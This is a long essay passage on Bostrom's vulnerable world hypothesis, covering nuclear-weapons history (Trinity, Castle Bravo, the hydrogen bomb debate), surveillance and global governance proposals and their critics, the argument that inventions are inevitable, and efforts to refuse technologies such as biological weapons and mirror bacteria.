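Bostrom's *Type-1* vulnerability, the easy bomb, is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same people could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

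In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, mainly because nobody could find all their missile submarines, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect and one nuclear explosion wrecks distant warheads. Whichever side struck first would escape almost unharmed, so two governments that both wanted peace might go to war because each feared that the other was about to attack. The real world may have come closer to this than planners believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for a time American forces knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

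A *Type-2b* vulnerability arises when many people each do slight damage because they have an incentive to, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, where emissions that would warm our world by about 3°C cause 15 or 20°C of warming. No single driver or power station operator would make a noticeable difference, so none would have much reason to stop. Morrow's overfished fishery has the same structure on a smaller scale.

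In a *Type-0* vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who believe they are acting sensibly set off a disaster by accident, without bad motives or bad incentives. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before reached on Earth and might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations. They indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the Trinity test confirmed this in 1945. A 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable", because the reasoning was complex and had little experimental support.

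Nine years after Trinity, American weapons scientists got another calculation badly wrong. They expected an early hydrogen bomb, tested at Castle Bravo in 1954, to release 6 megatons, and they were confident of a figure between 4 and 8. It released 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The scientists had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction, but the lithium-7 contributed even more. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

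Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about the atmosphere. The two problems involved different physics, so a mistake about one is little evidence about the other. But Castle Bravo does show that experts' stated margin of error can leave out the thing that matters most, in this case an isotope they had dismissed. If experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but make a serious mistake in one of every thousand such calculations, the possibility of a mistake is a much bigger worry than the chance they calculated.

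Rivalry could have played a part in the ignition case too. Bostrom supposes that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. Everyone would have been better off waiting, but the project's leaders feared that Hitler would not wait. They might therefore have gone ahead, which would make it a Type-2a case. He also imagines an accident without rivalry, in which a particle-physics experiment unexpectedly converts the whole planet into "strange matter". Physicists have analysed that possibility and consider the chance negligible, though their analysis could also contain a mistake.

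### One person in a million

The easy bomb is especially hard to guard against because so few people need to want a disaster. Suppose 10 million people could use some weapon, one in a million of them would want to, and each of those tried once a year with a one-in-ten chance of success:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1

There would be ten attempts a year and, on average, one successful attack. These numbers are only an illustration, although Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If each successful attack destroyed one city, civilization could last a long time at this rate. If each one started a pandemic that killed billions, the chance of getting through a year without such a pandemic would be about 35 per cent, and through ten years about 3 in 100,000.

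The calculation assumes that people able to make the weapon are as likely as anyone else to want to use it. That may be too pessimistic, because experts have usually spent years in training and have careers to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, but neither killed large numbers of people with them. But the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at a US Army laboratory. And if a weapon took hardly any training to make, the people able to make it would no longer be mostly experts with careers to lose.

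Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The pandemic example shows why. With five attempts a year instead of ten, the chance of getting through ten years is still only about half of 1 per cent.

His own, more general reason is that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a weapon that hasn't been invented yet. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the true figure may be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. He therefore treats each tenfold step in the number of attackers needed as roughly equally likely.

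Suppose 10,000 people are willing and able to attack, and the number needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps between 1 and 10,000. Halving the residual saves civilization only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000. That doubling covers about 0.3 of a step (the logarithm of 2 to base 10), so the chance is 0.3 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 per cent. With three steps it would be 10 per cent, and with six 5 per cent, which matches Bostrom's range. The result depends on how uncertain we are about the number needed. If we knew that devastation would take nearly everyone who was willing, halving their number would remove most of the danger.

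### Policing the world

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe. The first is to stop technological development everywhere, which he thinks is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He is more hopeful about avoiding particular lines of research and slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear electricity would hardly make up for bombs being easier to build. The second is to change people's motives. This could help in a world where striking first is safe, which would be much less alarming if the rivals got on as well as Finland and Sweden do, but it would do little about the apocalyptic residual. The other two are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

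To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. The Orwellian naming is deliberate. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It would have to be ready before anyone drew the black ball, because a discovery might be misused within hours or days.

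Surveillance wouldn't prevent a safe first strike, because a government would launch it, and Bostrom thinks more powerful states could even make war more likely. He proposes a global authority that could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. The authority might also keep some weapons in case a country cheated. Stopping attacks with an easily made germ would require both policing and global governance, since an attacker could work in any country that refused to watch its citizens.

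Bostrom acknowledges that these remedies are dangerous. Surveillance could help a despot put down a rebellion, or an intolerant majority hunt out people with unpopular beliefs. If a world government fell into the wrong hands, political progress could end for good, because no other country would be left to show a better way. Mistakes would also be a serious problem. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are 8,000 of them. A system that caught them all but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag 8 million innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To achieve even that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000.

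Bostrom offers his hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and governance, a reason that carries more weight the more likely the hypothesis is, but he gives no overall verdict. Critics often misread him as recommending the panopticon, which is understandable because he claims that a general ability to survive inventions like the easy bomb would require worldwide real-time surveillance. The first steps he suggests are modest, including background checks on staff in some biology laboratories, limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, and better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

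### Do the balls keep their colour?

If every draw from Bostrom's urn carried the same small chance of a black ball, anyone who kept drawing would almost certainly get one eventually, which is a stronger conclusion than Bostrom reaches. But one invention can make another less dangerous. Medical advances over the past century, for instance, have made it harder for a man-made germ to cause a pandemic. If the first draw carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster and every draw makes the next one 10 per cent less risky, the total risk never exceeds about 10 per cent, so humanity has roughly a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

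Bostrom accepts that inventions affect one another. He suggests picturing some of the balls as joined by elastic bands, and he describes vulnerabilities that begin when somebody discovers a danger and end when protection becomes affordable. His hypothesis requires only that some dangerous set of capabilities eventually arrives and that protection does not come in time, so the risk need not be constant. It is a factual question whether the risk falls fast enough to prevent that. The risk may well rise for a while, since a cheap machine for making DNA could help somebody design a germ as well as a vaccine. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent because there is still no reliable protection against them.

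The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok draws the opposite lesson, that research should be broader and faster. In his simplest case, the urn holds only a black ball and its antidote. Someone who draws one ball at a time has an even chance of getting the black one first, but drawing both together always provides the antidote. Speed also helps if the black ball doesn't do its damage at once. If a weapon carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year until an antidote arrives, the total risk is just under 40 per cent over a 50-year wait and about 22 per cent over 25 years.

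Tabarrok has to assume that every black ball has an antidote. He thinks this is almost certain because technology is so powerful and varied, but that is weak support for the claim. His model also assumes that everyone benefits from a discovery at once. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but smallpox went on killing people until the 1970s. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, whereas a vaccine has to reach a large part of the population. Faster research would also bring the black balls sooner, possibly before anyone had distributed the antidotes.

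Tabarrok's argument works well against slowing all research equally, because that would delay antidotes as much as weapons. It is weaker against Bostrom's proposal to slow only the most dangerous research, although Tabarrok doubts that governments can reliably identify that research.

### Who watches the watchers?

Tabarrok also argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own people. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million, or about 1 per cent of the world's population at the time. That is far below Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold, but people could flee China to neighbouring countries, which would be impossible under a world state. Tabarrok expects such a state to put its own survival first. It would suppress any invention that might weaken its control, including some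 antidotes, and would look for new weapons to deter rebels, so it might draw black balls on purpose. Its rulers also might not solve the problems they had the power to solve, just as almost every country still pays farm subsidies even though economists have condemned them for centuries.

Bostrom answers that the designers of a surveillance system could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone saw the recordings, and could hide people's identities unless they were needed for an investigation. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in panic after the first attack. This is plausible, as governments expanded surveillance quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the careful system would work only if later governments kept to the original restrictions, and Bostrom himself quotes a warning that such a system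 would be hard to dismantle once built.

Another difficulty is that he counts institutional designs and ideologies as technologies, so a world surveillance state could itself turn out to be a black ball. He comes close to saying this in a note, where he imagines rulers whose AI police force can suppress any resistance, so that they can kill much of their own population without fear of revolt. Choosing between the dangers of easy mass destruction and permanent tyranny would require an estimate of each, and nobody has a good one. Until somebody does, the case for building a worldwide surveillance system in advance is weak. The case for monitoring DNA synthesis and the riskiest laboratories is much stronger, because those measures have few drawbacks even if the hypothesis is false.

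### Collapse without a black ball

All these arguments assume that the danger comes from particular inventions. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, suggests that civilization might collapse even if the urn contained no black ball at all. As people accumulate white and grey balls, the systems they live by depend on more and more other systems. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, then the probability that the whole system fails is:

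1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ)

With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing.

Farming is his main example. A traditional farm needed a family, some draught animals and a blacksmith, and a farmer who lost an ox could often borrow one from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and when one of those fails, it probably fails for the neighbours too. Such dependence can be hard to see in advance. After the 2011 tsunami shut a factory in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from that one factory.

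Manheim thinks firms will spend too little on preventing such failures, because a firm that collapses doesn't pay for the damage to everyone else. Moderate spending could even make matters worse, since rarer failures give people more time to build complicated systems on top of a weakness. By the time they notice it, they may have scrapped the old equipment and lost the workers who knew how to use it. This form of lock-in can happen without any rivalry between states.

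He lists what would prove him wrong. New technologies might turn out to favour robustness over efficiency, people might become so rich that they could afford backups for everything, or engineers might learn to spot weak points in advance. Collapse would also require failures to spread from one system to another, or to happen together. His examples show that this can happen, but they are far from devastating, since the car makers only ran short of some colours. Long supply chains also protect people. A region whose harvest fails can now buy food from another continent, which a medieval village could not do. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of research, but the claim that collapse becomes practically certain in the long run remains a conjecture.

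If Manheim is even partly right, it is a mistake to judge inventions only one at a time, because each could be harmless by itself. Policing would not help, since nobody intends the damage, but governments could pay for the resilience that firms neglect. Fragility would also make nuclear weapons more dangerous. A nuclear war that spared most of a country's people could still starve them if it destroyed the fuel, electricity and transport that modern farms depend on.

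## The case that the invention is coming anyway

Some people think nobody could have decided against having the bomb, although its defenders and critics both tend to assume that somebody could. If one country or scientist refuses to make a dangerous thing, they argue, another will make it, and the refusal affects only who gets it first. People argued this way about the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, and AI developers now say the same about one another. People who accept this argument see little point in asking whether the invention makes the world worse, and would ask instead who will have it, when, and whether any protection will arrive first.

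An inevitable invention can still be bad, so the argument doesn't refute critics who think the bomb made the world worse. At most it shows that their conclusion gives nobody a reason to refuse to build it, and even that needs further premises. Expecting a house to be burgled tonight doesn't give someone permission to burgle it. A builder also has to show that getting the invention first will do some good, or that holding back would be dangerous.

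### "Someone will" and "someone will soon"

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, gave the argument an early and influential form. He wrote that for two centuries industrial societies had coped with the upheaval from new machines by expanding into more territory and merging into larger political units. By 1955 weapons and communications reached across the whole earth, so there was nowhere left to expand. He expected the resulting crisis to grow far worse by 1980. He did not blame technology, which he called "always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly". He saw no hope in banning the dangerous parts, because he thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate and that military science can be kept secret for about five years at most. The only safeguard he could see was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

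Von Neumann wasn't a neutral observer, since he had helped design the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. His figure of five years roughly fits the Soviet Union, which tested an atomic bomb four years after the Americans did, but it doesn't fit most other countries. Seventy years after his essay, only a handful of states have built a hydrogen bomb, although the basic idea has been public for decades.

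In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed the more general *technological completion conjecture*, that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This is plausible over a long enough period, because an idea that one generation rejects remains available to the next. But the conjecture has no deadline. If somebody is bound to build a weapon within 300 years, a government that builds it this year has brought it forward by up to 300 years, and everyone who lives in between has to live with it. Anyone who wants to justify building it now has to make a much stronger claim, which evidence can count against. They have to claim that somebody else will build it *soon*, and that this would leave too little time to catch up or find a defence.

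One laboratory's refusal matters less when many others could do the work. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 20 per cent chance of making some invention within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, and if one laboratory drops out it is still 87 per cent. With only two laboratories, a withdrawal cuts the chance from 36 per cent to 20 per cent. Real rivals also react to each other, which this calculation leaves out. A withdrawal may lower the chance by far more if the second laboratory is working on the project mainly because it fears the first, and by less if the second sees a chance to get ahead.

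### The race against Hitler

Leo Szilard tried to gain time through secrecy. In early 1939 he asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish findings on whether uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and within days two chemists in Hamburg had written to the German War Office about nuclear explosives. Szilard had more success in 1940, when Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German researchers got a worse result from less pure graphite and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer, though historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence contributed.

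American journals soon stopped printing papers on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American names had disappeared from the journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's campaign, credits it with limited or ambiguous success at best. Grace thinks it made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to and helped prepare the way for later censorship. Such secrecy can delay a rival by months or a few years, which could matter in a war, but it does not stop the rival from working.

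The fear of a German bomb was reasonable when the project began. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, and it controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who began research on the bomb in England, wrote in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that he had convinced himself only the threat of retaliation would stop Germany from using such a weapon, and that he never meant the Allies to use theirs, even against the Germans. He joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944. He recalled that in March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

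The German army gave up hope of a wartime bomb in 1942 and handed the research back to civilians. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists did not yet have even a working reactor. Rotblat had already begun to doubt that his work was justified, but he stayed because, as he says in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out that the Germans would find a short cut. When he learned at the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project long before, he resigned. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

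Rotblat later said that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, and that some of these planned to join the debate about its use after the test. Others, he said, hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. None of these reasons involved a German bomb. The guess that "someone will soon" build one was sensible about Germany in 1942 but false by December 1944. The project continued, and because Rotblat was one scientist among thousands, his resignation did not noticeably slow it.

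For the years the scientists were deciding about, the argument that the bomb was coming anyway was much weaker than it seemed to them. No other country was trying to build one on anything like the American scale. The United States spent about two billion dollars, Britain had merged its work into the American project, and the German, Japanese and Soviet efforts were small. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union would very probably have built one eventually, since its physicists understood the principle, but without an American example and stolen American designs it might have taken until well into the 1950s. That date is a guess, and nobody can know whether the world would have been safer by the time a later bomb arrived.

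### Whether to build the Super

The Soviet test of August 1949 revived the argument. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, recalls that most American atomic scientists had expected a Soviet bomb within four or five years of the war, yet nearly everyone in Washington was astonished when the test took place within that time. Edward Teller and his allies wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, which would use an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger fusion reaction. They argued that the Soviet Union was certain to build one sooner or later, and that if the United States held back, it would at best become a second-class power and at worst might as well surrender. Teller already held this view in October 1945. Galison and Bernstein, in *In any light*, quote a letter he wrote to Fermi that month, saying that if the weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers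 to prevent it", and that scientists could only delay it by some years.

The Atomic Energy Commission put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and none of them would endorse an all-out effort to build the Super. They still supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report they recommended producing more uranium and plutonium, developing atomic weapons for use on the battlefield, and testing a "booster", in which a little fusion fuel makes an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient. They also thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years.

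The committee objected that the Super's explosive power had no upper limit. Once a design can ignite the fusion fuel, adding more deuterium, which is cheap, makes the explosion bigger, so only the difficulty of carrying the bomb restricts its size. The committee expected a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bombs of the day, usable only for killing enormous numbers of civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should promise unconditionally never to build it. They answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build one anyway by saying that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that America's stock of atomic bombs could answer any attack about as effectively.

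Fermi and his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi, who had both helped to make the first atomic bomb, wrote a separate statement. They argued that because the weapon's destructive power had no limit, its very existence and the knowledge of how to make it would endanger humanity as a whole, and they called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. Fermi testified in 1954 that he had wanted "to outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He and Rabi thought that other countries would probably detect a test even without inspectors, and that nobody could be confident a design worked without testing it.

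President Truman rejected the committee's advice on 31 January 1950. An official who was present said that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, on hearing that they could, said that the United States had no choice. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. Oppenheimer then changed his mind, largely because he had come to see a Soviet bomb as inevitable, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. The first test, called Mike, released 10 megatons on 1 November 1952, about a thousand times as much as the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union exploded a comparable design in November 1955.

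Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, later asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. In August 1953 it would still have tested a device that got part of its energy from fusion, as it actually did. That device yielded a few hundred kilotons, probably less than a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb that the Americans had tested the year before. The United States would have detected the test and begun a crash programme, with better computers than it had in 1950 and results from the booster tests. York estimated that it would have had a Super between September 1955 and April 1956.

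In the worst plausible case, the United States and the Soviet Union would have tested the weapon within a few months of each other. Since it usually takes years to get from a first test to a large stockpile, and the United States had more weapons factories, York concluded that the balance of power would hardly have changed. He thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would have tested it a year or two after the United States, because in reality the Mike test showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to it. He also saw a chance, well below even, that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both in power and could have agreed to do without the weapon.

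The point about fallout is doubtful, because Soviet designers later denied learning anything from it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, also gives little support to the committee's hope of setting an example. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on. York assumed the same, and his conclusion still holds. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, but he also needed to know how much it would matter if they built it first. It probably would not have mattered much, because the United States could already destroy Soviet cities with atomic bombs and would have seen a Soviet test. York had the benefit of hindsight, and in 1950 nobody could be sure that a crash programme started in 1953 would succeed so quickly. But the committee had already made the central point about atomic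 bombs in October 1949.

### Changing the order

Even if the Soviet Union was going to build a hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did, delaying it by a few years might still have been worthwhile. *Differential technological development* applies this idea by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first. Bostrom points out that this makes sense even for someone who thinks inventions are inevitable. Suppose a new germ weapon will arrive in 20 years and a vaccine in 30, and the weapon carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in each year without a vaccine. The risk over those ten years is about 10 per cent. If people delay the weapon by five years and bring the vaccine forward by five, both arrive in year 25 and there is no period without a vaccine.

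Delay can help even if no specific protection is on the way. Politics changes, so a weapon that arrives ten years later may arrive when governments are friendlier to each other. Institutions may also improve. The first American satellites able to photograph Soviet missile sites flew in 1960, eight years after Mike, and the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with electronic locks against unauthorized use at about the same time. If these had come before the hydrogen bomb, an agreement to limit it would have been easier to check and a mistaken launch would have been less likely. The protective work that Bostrom would speed up includes methods of detecting secret weapons programmes.

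The approach depends on people recognizing the dangerous technology in advance. Bostrom concedes that it makes no sense if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise. He suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, so that someone feeling around in the urn gets a hint of a ball's colour before pulling it out. Von Neumann doubted that the hints were good enough. *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, a collection of extracts on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads him as thinking that differential development is doomed, and disagrees. The British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, change has become expensive.

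Von Neumann's pessimism seems right about basic research but too sweeping about particular projects. Nobody in 1932 could have known what the discovery of the neutron would lead to. By 1949, everyone on Oppenheimer's committee knew what the Super was for, and they could distinguish it from the booster even though both used fusion. A weapons project becomes easier to recognize as it nears completion, but that leaves less time to act.

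Sometimes there is no adequate protection to develop first. Bostrom accepts that differential development can't solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage over protection however far technology advances, as it may with nuclear weapons. Protection can also be dangerous. A country with a good missile shield could attack first and hope to stop the few missiles its victim had left, so a rival may find the shield as threatening as new missiles. Slowing a technology usually takes agreement among everyone able to develop it, but even without that agreement, people can speed up work on protection, such as vaccines.

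### Losing the skill and giving up the weapon

Some evidence suggests that inventions can be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi based their case for "uninvention" on the loss of tacit knowledge, and the United States later lost some by accident. In the 2000s it needed a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish an ageing warhead, but could no longer make it. It had shut the old plant, kept few records and lost most of the experienced staff. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars recovering the process. They discovered that it had depended on an impurity whose importance the original makers had never realized.

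The Fogbank case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that skill is easily lost, but the Americans did recover it, with the help of old samples and a working weapons industry. A world that had given up nuclear weapons for fifty years would find that harder. However, the skill fades only where people have stopped using it, and nine states still employ weapons designers. Uninvention therefore can't bring about disarmament, though it could make disarmament more durable once it had happened.

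South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. By the end of the 1980s it had six simple bombs that used highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after he took office in 1989. Engineers took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium, and officials destroyed the design documents. South Africa signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the arsenal to parliament in 1993.

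South Africa's decision to give up the bomb was easier than it would be for most nuclear states. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat had faded, and the government badly wanted to end the country's isolation. It was also preparing to negotiate an end to white rule, and many people suspect it did not want its successors to inherit the bomb. South Africa kept its enriched uranium and many of its experts, so it could have reversed the decision, but it has shown no sign of wanting to. The case disproves the claim that no state ever gives up the bomb, but it is much weaker evidence about what rivals that still fear each other would do.

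### Treaties with and without trust

The most ambitious attempt to stop a nuclear arms race came in 1946, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of uranium and other raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The idea came largely from Oppenheimer and Rabi. Drawing on a study by Zaidi and Dafoe, Hatz describes 1944 to 1951 as a brief period when the shock of the bomb led governments to seriously discuss proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

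Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the system of control was working, and the Soviet Union could not have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviets wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. According to Hatz, researchers blame the failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics, and one group concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. That suspicion was reasonable, since the Americans would still have had the experience of building bombs after giving theirs up. Stalin's programme was also well under way, and he might have rejected fairer terms. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so it was already too late for an agreement between equals.

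Efforts to ban biological weapons began more encouragingly but turned out worse. In 1969 President Nixon renounced the weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, opened for signature in 1972. More than 180 states have since joined, but the convention has no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it, then set up a secret programme, partly disguised as civilian biotechnology, that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian arm, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed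 the Americans were cheating too.

The Soviet programme gives some support to the belief that all weapons are inevitable. American restraint did not stop it, and the treaty gave the United States no way to discover it. Yet Nixon made the opposite decision about the same weapons, and the United States lost very little by it. Its nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack, and Oppenheimer's committee had made almost exactly the same argument about the Super. Germs were also unreliable weapons that might infect the attacker's own troops.

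### Mirror life

The newest attempt to refuse a technology concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Most of the molecules of life can take left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and living things nearly always use the same form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* against creating one, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had once seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

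They changed their minds after looking into what such a bacterium might do outside the laboratory. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium in time, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It would have less usable food, but the scientists thought a sufficiently robust one might still spread through people, animals and plants. The harm would be irreversible, because nobody could get the bacteria back. The danger remains theoretical, because no mirror bacterium exists to test. British scientific advisers have pointed out that the reversed structure might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on the Russian-language site kz24.news.

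The call has won considerable support but few binding rules. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research with a risk of misuse. The strongest step so far is a US policy on high-risk biological research, issued on 28 July 2026. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) points out that a footnote in the policy lists creating mirror organisms among the prohibited work.

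The American policy covers only federally funded research. Researchers who break it can lose their federal grants and be ineligible for new ones in the life sciences for up to five years. Congress would have to pass a law to cover privately funded work. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life and that scientists disagreed about such bans. Some opponents argue from history. The essay *Mirror Life* cites Alexander Titus, a writer on biotechnology policy, who argues that people also predicted disaster from recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops, but that both brought benefits without the predicted disasters. His argument is a fair warning against panic, but researchers lifted their voluntary pause on recombinant DNA within about a year, once they had agreed on safety rules, so that case also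 shows that waiting need not set research back much.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks mirror life should be easier to refuse than nuclear weapons were. Experts are already warning about it, probably at least ten years before anyone could make it. Mirror bacteria also seem to offer few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, and some people once hoped to use nuclear explosions for large-scale excavation. Mirror *molecules* are useful, since drugs made from them may last longer in the body, but chemists can make these molecules without a living mirror cell.

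Refusing to make mirror life will get harder if the work gets easier. Scientists have already taken early steps towards mirror bacteria, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), and mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins could be important precursors. Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing. Part of the danger comes from combining two respectable lines of research, one on mirror molecules and the other on building an ordinary cell from scratch, an example of von Neumann's point that useful and harmful techniques lie close together. Banning only the last step would block little useful research, but as the other steps are completed, a determined group would have less left to do to make the organism. Stopping work on the precursors would give more protection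 but block more useful research. Governments that want to keep the option of refusing will probably have to restrict some precursors, especially mirror genomes, while only a few well-funded laboratories could make them.

### Why some refusals lasted

The refusals that have lasted were made by people who thought they were giving up little. Nixon had other weapons, de Klerk no longer needed his nuclear weapons, and biologists can make useful mirror molecules without making mirror bacteria. None of them had to trust a rival first. The Baruch Plan failed partly because it required a suspicious Soviet Union to forgo a weapon that it thought vital and that the United States already had. Inspection helps when people fear one another, but the United States kept to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections.

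If that is right, much depends on whether leaders judge their needs correctly, and they seem to have judged them badly when deciding to build both the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb. The scientists at Los Alamos were racing against a German bomb that did not exist, and Truman overestimated the danger of being second to build the hydrogen bomb. Such mistakes are hard to avoid in a war or a crisis, when underestimating an enemy looks far worse than overestimating one. They are easier to correct if someone has the job of checking whether the rival is close, and the authority to stop the work if it is not.

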